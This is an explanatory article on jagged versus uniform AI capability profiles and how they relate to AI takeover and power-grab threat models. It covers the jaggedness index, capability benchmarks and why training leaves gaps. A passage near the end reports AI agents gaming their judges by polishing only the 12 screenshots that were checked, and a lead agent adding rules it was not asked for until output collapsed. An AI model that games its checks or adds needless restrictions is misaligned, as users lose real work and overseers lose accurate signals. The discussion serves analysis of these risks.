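# Uneven and uniform capability profiles in advanced AI: coordination, persuasion and control of institutions

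## What even and uneven capability profiles are

A capability profile describes how capable a system is in each of several domains, which are classes of problems such as proving theorems, writing software or persuading a customer to buy something. A system with a uniform profile has about the same level of ability relative to humans in every domain. A system with an uneven profile, which many writers call "jagged", has levels that differ widely between domains. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have so far had uneven profiles.

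The shape of the capability profile matters to a long-running claim that advanced AI systems could coordinate with one another on a large scale, persuade people and gain control of institutions. Many versions of the claim assume a system that surpasses humans at everything. If a system is far better than any human at mathematics and programming but only competent at dealing with people, the claim needs a separate argument, because coordination, persuasion and institutional control draw on different abilities from mathematics and programming.

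A few terms recur throughout the debate. An AI agent is a model that works with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many actions in a row towards a goal. Copies of a model are separate running instances of the same program, which can work on different tasks at the same time. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare systems. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users meant it to have. In a takeover, AI systems acting against human wishes seize lasting control over society, whereas in a power grab a person or small group uses AI to seize such control.

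### Levels, peaks, gaps and floors

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016, divides performance within a domain into five levels:

- subhuman: worse than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time
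- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin
- optimal: as good as it is possible to be

The scale includes the optimal level because some domains have a limit on performance. A careful adult can always draw at tic-tac-toe, even against perfect play, so no machine can be strongly superhuman at it. Arbital adds that a superintelligence with a strong enough preference for winning a real game might sabotage its opponent, which would move the contest into a domain where performance can far exceed human ability.

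The scale is coarse in the middle, because most human expertise lies between par-human and weakly superhuman. A good trial lawyer, for example, is far better in court than most people but still loses to other lawyers. "Competent" here means a level within that range, roughly that of a capable professional.

A peak is a domain where a system performs far above its own average level, and a gap is a domain where it performs far below that level. A system can therefore have a gap in a domain where it still outperforms most adults. For example, a system with superhuman ability in almost every domain but only a professional's skill at negotiation has a gap in negotiation.

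A system's floor is the lowest level it reaches across the domains considered. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats general intelligence as a floor of this kind, with spikes of ability rising above it. The floor depends on the list of domains, since adding a domain can lower it but never raise it. It also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. Psychologists' frameworks divide cognition into ten to twenty broad abilities, and an average over such a broad category can hide a serious gap inside it.

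### Superintelligence and three imaginary systems

The best-known definition of a superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It requires cognitive performance above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is a condition on the whole capability profile. If *a*ᵢ is a system's lead over humans in domain *i*, then *a*ᵢ must be positive in virtually every domain. The definition therefore constrains the smallest *a*ᵢ (a few exceptions aside) rather than the average, so a large lead in mathematics cannot make up for a gap in persuasion.

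Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only sets a high minimum level of ability, so a system that meets it could exceed humans by more in mathematics than in music. But once a system is far beyond every human in both, the difference matters little in a contest with humans, and it is fair to treat Bostrom's superintelligence as having a uniform profile.

Bostrom also used a looser wording, quoted in a lecture by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in which superintelligences outperform the best human minds across "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explains that the definition needs "many" because machines have long beaten people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. But "many" is weaker than "virtually all", so a system that excels in a dozen broad domains but falls short in two or three could meet the looser wording and fail the stricter one. Arbital's definition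 is stricter than both and requires strongly superhuman or optimal performance across all cognitive domains. The statistician I. J. Good similarly described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Bostrom predicts in *Superintelligence* that early AI systems will be uneven, with very different strengths and weaknesses from biological minds, but that they could eventually overcome any initial weakness. Milan quotes the passage in *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter on "cognitive superpowers" (abilities that would help an AI gain power), also starts from the idea that AI agents might have very different skill profiles. The disagreement is over how long the gaps last and what a system can do while it has them.

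Three imaginary systems help to keep the possibilities apart:

- The uniform system is far above the best humans at everything.
- The uneven system is far above the best humans in mathematics, programming and hacking, and competent in persuasion and planning.
- The gapped system has the same peaks as the uneven system but is below ordinary adults in some domains.

Tests of mathematics and programming alone could not distinguish the uneven system from the gapped one. The uneven system has no human-level weakness for an opponent to exploit, though in some areas it has no great advantage. The gapped system does have weaknesses, and how much they protect anyone depends on whether its plans require the abilities it is weak in.

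### What unevenness is measured against

Raw scores from different domains, such as a chess rating and the share of voters a speech wins over, have no common unit. Comparing a system with people provides one, for instance the number of standard deviations by which the system exceeds the human average. Morris and colleagues base their "jaggedness index" on such comparisons and call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Their baseline is a population because individual people are uneven too. A population still has strengths and weaknesses. Almost all adults recognise faces easily and multiply long numbers badly, so a machine with exactly this pattern would count as smooth.

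A human baseline is arbitrary as a measure of minds in general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest chess player ever but is good only by human standards, since programs on ordinary computers play much better. For questions of power, a human baseline is the natural choice because the opponents are people and their organisations. It still matters which people are used for the comparison. The uneven system's persuasion looks like a strength next to ordinary adults but unremarkable next to professional campaigners.

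### Narrowness, unreliability and tools

An uneven system can play chess, read a contract and learn the rules of another board game, though it does some of these things no better than a person would. A chess program is narrow rather than uneven, because it excels at chess and can do nothing else.

Unreliability within a single domain is a separate issue. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes experiments in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size. All the models they tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. The experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have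 since replaced those tested.

Mitchell counts these failures as jaggedness. It is clearer to treat them separately from the profile, because a profile shows a system's typical level in a domain, and unreliability is the variation around that level. This variation matters most in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 95 percent of the time and cannot notice and fix its mistakes, it completes a plan of twenty independent steps only about 36 percent of the time.

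Tools also change the profile. A model that multiplies badly can call a calculator, which closes the gap in the combined system without changing the model. Morris and colleagues distinguish the model layer from the system layer, which includes tools and interfaces. Their method compares a bare model with unaided people, which they acknowledge is a simplification, since in practice both have calculators and search engines. An estimate of what AI could do in the world has to compare the system layer with people who also have their tools.

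### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The observation is much older than the word. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, while it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* describes the experience behind this remark. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only had to reason worked at about the level of first-year university students, but even the best software for controlling the robots needed hours to locate and lift a few blocks, and the robots often failed outright. Moravec argued that evolution has refined perception and movement for a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000,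 so the skills that feel effortless are harder to build.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). A proper test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines, then plot the two ratings against each other. Narayanan says nobody has done this. Researchers discuss the tasks on which people and machines differ, and overlook those that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices). Leaving out those two groups produces an inverse relation whether or not one exists. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that machines lacked, until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012.

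This is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting. But a machine's profile can be uneven by human standards without an inverse relation between a task's difficulty for humans and its difficulty for AI, because a weak correlation is enough. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, states this weaker version of the paradox, that the correlation is weak at best. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

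The term "jagged" entered the discussion with a study of management consultants, first released as a working paper in September 2023. The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4, according to pretests. In this half, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and received quality grades at least about 30 percent higher than those without AI.

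The other half worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 could not solve it without human guidance. Without AI, 84 percent of consultants reached the correct answer. The share was 71 percent with GPT-4 and 60 percent with GPT-4 plus the introduction. The consultants with AI still wrote answers that scored higher for coherence. The two kinds of work seemed about equally hard to people, and the consultants could not easily see where the model's ability ended.

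GPT-4 is long out of date, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on either side of the frontier, so the size of the effects doesn't show how uneven AI is overall. The experiment also measured people working with a model rather than the capability profile of the model itself. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced the use of "jagged" to describe models themselves. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026) records that on July 25, 2024, he posted about "jagged intelligence", meaning that leading language models could solve complex mathematical problems and yet get wrong which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that the word might have come from there. By April 2026 the phrase was appearing in the general press, and *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz,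 2026) credited it to Karpathy.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics hold that intelligence is not a single quantity and that arguments about superintelligence therefore fail. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do, a quantity along one dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. The essay objects that Bostrom switches between them. In the argument for runaway self-improvement, a system better than humans at every cognitive task is better at building AI, so it can raise its own intelligence, which makes it better still at building AI. The first step relies on the broad conception, but the exponential growth relies on a single number that feeds back into itself. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there is no such number. If it is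 something like IQ, a high score does not guarantee any talent for building AI. Similarly, skill at planning does not by itself give a system the ability to manipulate people.

A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could improve on several variables at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all of human reasoning ability. The feedback loop also doesn't require general intelligence. A system skilled at AI research might build successors that are better at it, and a sufficiently skilled successor might then train for persuasion or planning. Using one ability to gain another is called conversion, and whether it works for a given pair of abilities is an empirical question.

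Goldfeder and colleagues make the related objection that human intelligence is itself specialised for the tasks our ancestors needed to survive. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk answered that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem, as a reason to expect specialised systems to outperform general ones.

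But the theorem concerns all possible problems, and the domains in which people compete for power are a very small part of those. The paper itself proposes an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Such an AI would have a nearly uniform profile if it used that capacity everywhere.

The objection is right in one respect: concluding that a machine brilliant at mathematics is also a cunning strategist requires evidence about strategy. The assumption comes naturally because, as The Yale Review essay notes, one skill often predicts similar skills among people. But a system can be strong in every ability even if the abilities are separate, so the objection does not rule out a uniform system. It also does not show that an uneven system is harmless.

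## How unevenness is measured and how uneven systems are now

Measuring unevenness requires a list of tasks, a common scale for the scores and a way to express how much the scores differ. Morris and colleagues combine these in their jaggedness index, which reduces a capability profile to one number.

### How the jaggedness index works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the tasks. They can represent cognitive abilities (such as memory), practical skills (such as coding) or the work that people actually give to models. Databases of occupational skills run to about 14,000 entries, so a list of practical skills tends to be either very long or somewhat arbitrary.
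2. Compare each score with human scores. If the model scores *x*ᵢ on task *i*, and people average *μ*ᵢ with a standard deviation of *σ*ᵢ, the model's z-score is (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average.
3. Clip the extremes. Pick a limit *C*, such as 3, then replace any z-score above *C* with *C* and any below −*C* with −*C*. Without this step one enormous lead could swamp everything else, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score.
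4. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. With *N* tasks, clipped scores *z*ᵢ and their mean *z̄*, the index is *J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²].

*J* ranges from 0 to *C*. It is 0 when the system is the same distance from the human average on every task, and it is *C* only when half the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. On AIME 2025, a 15-problem mathematics contest for strong American school students, people solve 6.24 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41 percent, for a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores, or 1.50. A later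 model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47. Visual reasoning had improved more than mathematics, so the profile was smoother and *J* fell to 0.91.

Both models are now old, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, leaving proper estimates to later research. The example still shows that the result depends heavily on the tests. A perfect score on AIME counts as only 2.50 standard deviations, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 as only 1.57. A system that made no mistakes on either test would therefore still look slightly jagged, with a *J* of 0.47. Gemini's mathematics score had little room left to rise, which may account for part of the fall in *J*.

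The comparison groups also differ, because the mathematics scores are relative to people good enough to sit the contest and the puzzle scores to people in general. If the mathematics scores were relative to ordinary adults, they would be higher for both models, and *J* would be higher too.

### What a single number hides

Suppose that a profile covers four domains, with *C* set at 3:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Persuasion | Strategy | *J* |
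|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specialist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Political specialist | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Average at everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very high at everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Very high except in strategy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Average except in strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.30 |

*J* does not measure which abilities are high or how high they are. The technical and political specialists have the same *J*, although only the political specialist is unusually good at winning people over or outmanoeuvring them. A system with an average adult's abilities and one that is very good at everything both score 0. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth system can be better or worse than people and that a single number loses detail, so they propose publishing the profile as well.

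Clipping hides the largest peaks. If human scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average, or about 1,350 people in a city of a million. With *C* at 3, a gifted local mathematician and a system that outdoes every mathematician alive receive the same score. Raw z-scores of (10, 10, 0, 0) would give a *J* of 5, but after clipping they become (3, 3, 0, 0) and give 1.50 again. The index is therefore poorly suited to systems far above the best humans, the kind discussed in arguments about superintelligence.

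*J* depends on the list of tasks as much as on the scores. If the tester splits mathematics into ten branches and the technical specialist scores 3 in each, its *J* drops from 1.50 to 1.08 even though the system has not changed. This is a small problem when comparing successive models on a fixed list, where a change in *J* is informative, but a large one when comparing two systems that different people tested on different lists.

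### Average scores and the errors people meet

Averages can also make a system look more dependable than it is in use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI model to a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the model has learned to answer correctly. For tasks between pylons, it has to guess from the nearest ones, so long spans are unsafe. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

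In Gans's full model, the pylons stand at random points, and the span a walker is standing on is, on average, twice as long as the average span of the bridge. Gans treats a larger AI model as a bridge with more pylons. Doubling the number of pylons halves the spans in the example to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer. The long spans still make up 80 percent of the distance, so relative unevenness stays the same.

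This theoretical result assumes that a model's knowledge is scattered at random with the same density everywhere, but developers do not train models that way. It also concerns reliability on neighbouring tasks more than differences between whole domains. Even so, it gives a reason to doubt that a good average shows a system has no serious gaps.

The walker in the example cannot see the pylons. Gans also considers a user who can see them, and who crosses the short spans and avoids the long ones. Such a user can get value from a tool that would be too risky to use blindly. By the same reasoning, an AI agent free to choose its own methods could work around gaps in its abilities if it knew where they were.

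### Scores for separate abilities

A profile with named abilities keeps the information that *J* discards. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. They divide cognition into ten domains, give each a weight of 10 percent and add up the points. GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025, scored as follows:

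| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which means that neither could retain what it learned from recent experience. A system with no such memory could still score 90 percent overall, so the total score does not show a gap like this.

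Unlike the jaggedness index, the score records a system's level of ability, but only up to that of a well-educated adult. It can therefore identify where a system falls short of that level, but not how far the system exceeds it. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, and a system that could solve the subject's great open problems would also receive 10.

It also gives little weight to the abilities that matter most in dealing with people. On-the-spot reasoning is worth ten points, which planning and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) share with deduction, induction and adaptation. A system could therefore lose all ability to plan and drop only a few points. Persuasion is not among the listed abilities.

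Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, estimate abilities less directly. They liken an ability to the height an athlete can jump. The share of jumps cleared means little unless you know how high the bar was, so they first measured how demanding the test questions were. Two language models rated some 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks, from 0 to 5, on how much each demands of 18 capabilities. The researchers dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the rest into eight. They then used a statistical model to estimate each AI system's level of ability from the pattern of its right and wrong answers.

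The six systems, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles with very similar shapes. On a logarithmic scale, their average estimates were 5.59 for factual knowledge, 4.08 for social cognition, 4.02 for language, 1.99 for planning, 1.22 for reasoning about how to use things to reach a goal, and 0.29 for keeping track of objects. None was a leading model by late 2026.

These figures suggest that language models are weaker at planning than at understanding people. However, level 4 on one ability is not equivalent to level 4 on another, and Prunty and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels against human performance. The profile is uneven on their scale, but it might be more or less uneven when measured against people. The social questions test whether a model can tell what characters in a story believe or feel, which is a different skill from changing a real person's mind.

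The estimates also depend on how abilities are assumed to combine. On some tasks, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, while on others the weakest ability limits performance. Prunty and colleagues used a rule that gives the weakest ability the most weight but still counts the others, because it best recovered the known profiles of simulated systems. They leave open whether real tasks follow this rule. The raw results are much more even than the estimates. The systems correctly answered 65 percent of the questions involving social cognition and 46 percent of those involving object tracking.

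### Whether abilities rise together

Hendrycks and colleagues use domains that psychologists identified through more than a century of factor analysis. Researchers use this method to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It can show whether AI models that are better at one thing are usually better at the rest, but it does not measure how uneven any one model is.

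A strong general factor is compatible with a large and lasting gap between two abilities. For example, three models could have z-scores in mathematics and persuasion of (1, −2), (2, −1) and (3, 0). Both scores rise by one from each model to the next, so a factor analysis would find a single ability behind both. Yet every model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at persuasion, and each has a *J* of 1.50.

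The six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled look somewhat like this, with abilities varying more within each system than between systems. Six systems are too few to establish a general factor, and benchmarks make one hard to isolate because difficult questions usually demand several abilities at once. Scores on two tests can therefore move together because the tests overlap, even if the abilities are separate.

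The improvements were also uneven. The leading system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.25 for planning and the next best scored 2.37, while scores for knowledge and language varied comparatively little. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten domains in the AGI score and did not change in the other three. Applying the formula for *J* to the ten scores gives a spread of 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5. By that measure, the profile became slightly more uneven while the total doubled, whereas the profile appeared to become smoother between the two Gemini models. This is too little evidence to support a general trend in either direction.

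### The profile in late 2026

AI systems are currently strongest in mathematics. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that betting markets had expected a proof in 2035, and one leading mathematician had expected it in 2050 or later. Two months earlier, *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) had noted that an AI had apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though amid controversy.

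Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in black hole physics, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

Results like these fall outside the scale of the jaggedness index. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so every human score on that task and the standard deviation were zero. The z-score is therefore infinite, and clipping would reduce it to 3.

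The leading models still fail most of the hardest professional tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers eleven valuable fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. The best model scored 12 percent. Different models led in different fields. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading; Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering; and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and AI self-improvement. Almost every model scored zero in finance and law.

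Kan and colleagues looked for tasks that the leading models would usually fail, so the benchmark separates strong models from one another but does not compare them with people. An ordinary adult would presumably also score zero on the law tasks, so the models' zeros do not mean that they know less law than an ordinary adult. Safety filters also distort the profile. They sometimes intervened on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A low score in those fields can therefore reflect what a company allows its model to do as well as what the model is able to do. Kan and colleagues published the results a week before Fable 5.2 came out.

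Movement, long a weak point for AI, may be improving too. Anthropic reports that its new models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations before their release, but this does not show how close they are to moving as easily as people do.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes testing six models on real tasks from the office work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but they show that a model can lead a combined index and still fall short at a particular job.

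### Gaps in taste and judgement

The remaining weaknesses are harder to quantify. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, judges that it almost meets this standard and calls it "Jagged AGI". The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so a system could satisfy it without any skill at persuasion or running an institution.

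In one test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take twenty minutes of the owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had come up with the plan. But the plan assumed some infrastructure that did not exist yet, and Mollick stopped the experiment before launch, so it gives no evidence that the model can run a business.

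In another test, Fable 5.2 rebuilt a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors in the result, but the first version was joyless and the next included a childish game about ringing bells. The model also confidently explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It identified none of these problems itself, but fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

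The same weakness did more damage in a longer project, described in 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of Mollick's essay. Teams of AI agents had built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, and some of them repeated one another's ideas. Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents turned this into a contest in which AI judges voted on whether each new version beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots. The teams soon learned to improve only what the screenshots showed.

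The lead agent banned that trick and wrote stricter rules. It then added a rule for every new problem and never removed one. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, approving one world took most of a day, and daily output had fallen from hundreds of worlds to around ten. A research paper by the same model grew to 182 pages in a similar way, because the model added an analysis for each criticism and removed nothing.

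Nearly every project had its own critics and checkers, but they only found faults and added repairs. None checked whether the work had become too long or no longer served its purpose. In the terms of Gans's bridge, the agents could not locate the long spans, so they could not avoid them.

This is one user's experience with one model, and Mollick accepts part of the blame for giving a vague instruction. A separate team of Fable 5.2 agents, brought in as outside consultants, proposed changes that raised output to more than 30 worlds a day while keeping most of the quality checks. But Mollick himself noticed that something was wrong and decided to call them in.

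## Why AI abilities are uneven and whether the gaps will close

Most explanations of uneven ability concern practice. AI models become very good at tasks that they can attempt thousands of times with a reliable score after each attempt, and they improve more slowly at everything else. The gaps could close if developers, or AI systems that are good at AI research, find other ways to train the weaker abilities.

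### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs something to score each attempt. For a program, a set of tests can do this in seconds. For a proof, developers can use Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers call such tasks verifiable because a machine or a person can check the result quickly and easily.

Slow feedback hinders training even when it is accurate. Suppose a model needs 1,000 rounds of attempts, scores and adjustments to learn a skill. Training takes about 17 hours if each round takes a minute, but a thousand years if each round takes a year, as it might for a business plan. Trying many plans at once yields more data per round but does not shorten the wait for each round's results.

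METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared verifiable and open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR rates tasks by how long they take people. In its original set, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has written with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan about the gap between the two kinds of task.

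### The choice of training data

Developers also choose which abilities to train. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), a post by the blogger invertedpassion, describes a $10 billion industry that builds practice environments for AI companies. For example, to teach a model about buying a foreign company with borrowed money, an expert in such deals assembles realistic documents and spreadsheets and writes the criteria for success. AI companies buy these environments by the thousands. Work that many customers would pay to automate is likely to get an environment first.

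An expert's criteria can make a vague task partly verifiable. But the model may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing the job well, as Mollick's agents did when they improved only what the 12 screenshots showed.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows on a small scale how a choice of data creates a gap. It uses the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia had an algorithm solve a million randomly scrambled boards and wrote each solution as a string of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each move and one to mark the end. A small language model trained from scratch on these strings learned to predict the next symbol, and therefore the next move.

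The model solved 99.9 percent of 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. It solved two others with different moves and failed on the remaining two. Memorization cannot explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from completion. The model made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent. Every successful solution passes through a board one move from completion, so the model had made correct last moves thousands of times, and it failed only when such a board came at the start.

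This is because only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training puzzles probably included none. The model is tiny and imitates a single algorithm, whereas a leading model could write its own program to solve the puzzle. But the example shows that a model can be near-perfect on average and still fail on the easiest cases. Although this gap looks simple to fix, because a programmer can generate any number of easy boards by making a few moves from the solved position, nobody can generate successful election campaigns this way.

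In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks to predict the category of the next board in a game where each board has five slots containing weights. The category depended on the total weight in the first slot and on earlier boards. After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, but the other totals with only 5 to 10 percent. The networks had learned little beyond what the prediction required. In a related experiment, a network that calculated all five totals exactly started to make errors after a single training step that rewarded only the prediction. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

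### Practice in simulation

When real feedback is slow or expensive, developers can try to simulate it. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes much of AI's unevenness to the sim-to-real gap, a robotics term for the difference between a simulation and the world. The robotics company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk, fitting years of practice into a few hours, and the same model then worked on a real robot without changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because the hammer shifts in the hand, whereas the floor does not react to a walking robot. A small error in the simulated friction can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer.

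Go, programming languages and proofs in Lean have exact rules, so practice is nearly identical to the real task. But most office jobs involve other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

The argument is strongest for skills that a model has to learn by trial and error. Models also learn about people from an enormous amount of human writing, and a language model can simulate a customer or a voter. But if the simulated voter is slightly too trusting, a model that practises on it will learn arguments that fail with real voters.

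### Abilities that leave few traces

Some abilities are hard to learn from human writing. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) use the title phrase for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. Text records what people concluded much more often than how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach. People monitor their own thinking in private, have a particular insight only once, and use many of their social skills in conversations that never reach the internet.

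Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of the time to build a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code, including a board with draggable pieces, but the positions were usually invalid. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable but would at least have checked that the page served its purpose. Newer models have replaced all three, though Mollick's agents showed a similar weakness.

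Mineault and colleagues say that the tests AI companies publish with their models also neglect these abilities, and argue that companies improve what they test. They adapt a classification in which AI has made partial progress on planning, while AI researchers have rarely explored social reasoning, empathy and self-reflection. But little research on an ability doesn't always mean that AI lacks it. Prunty and colleagues estimated higher levels for social cognition than for planning, although their levels are not strictly comparable between abilities.

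If this explanation is right, the gaps could still close. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on eye movements, brain activity and recordings of people thinking aloud. If this training closes the gaps, a shortage of data was their only cause.

### Persuasion, strategy and coordination

The same causes suggest how hard it is to train the abilities that matter for gaining power:

| Ability | Speed of feedback | Cost of checking success | Available practice |
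|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming, for comparison | Seconds to hours | Very low | Unlimited problems with exact rules |
| Persuading one person in a conversation | Minutes to weeks | Moderate, since it takes real people | Written arguments, chats with users, simulated listeners |
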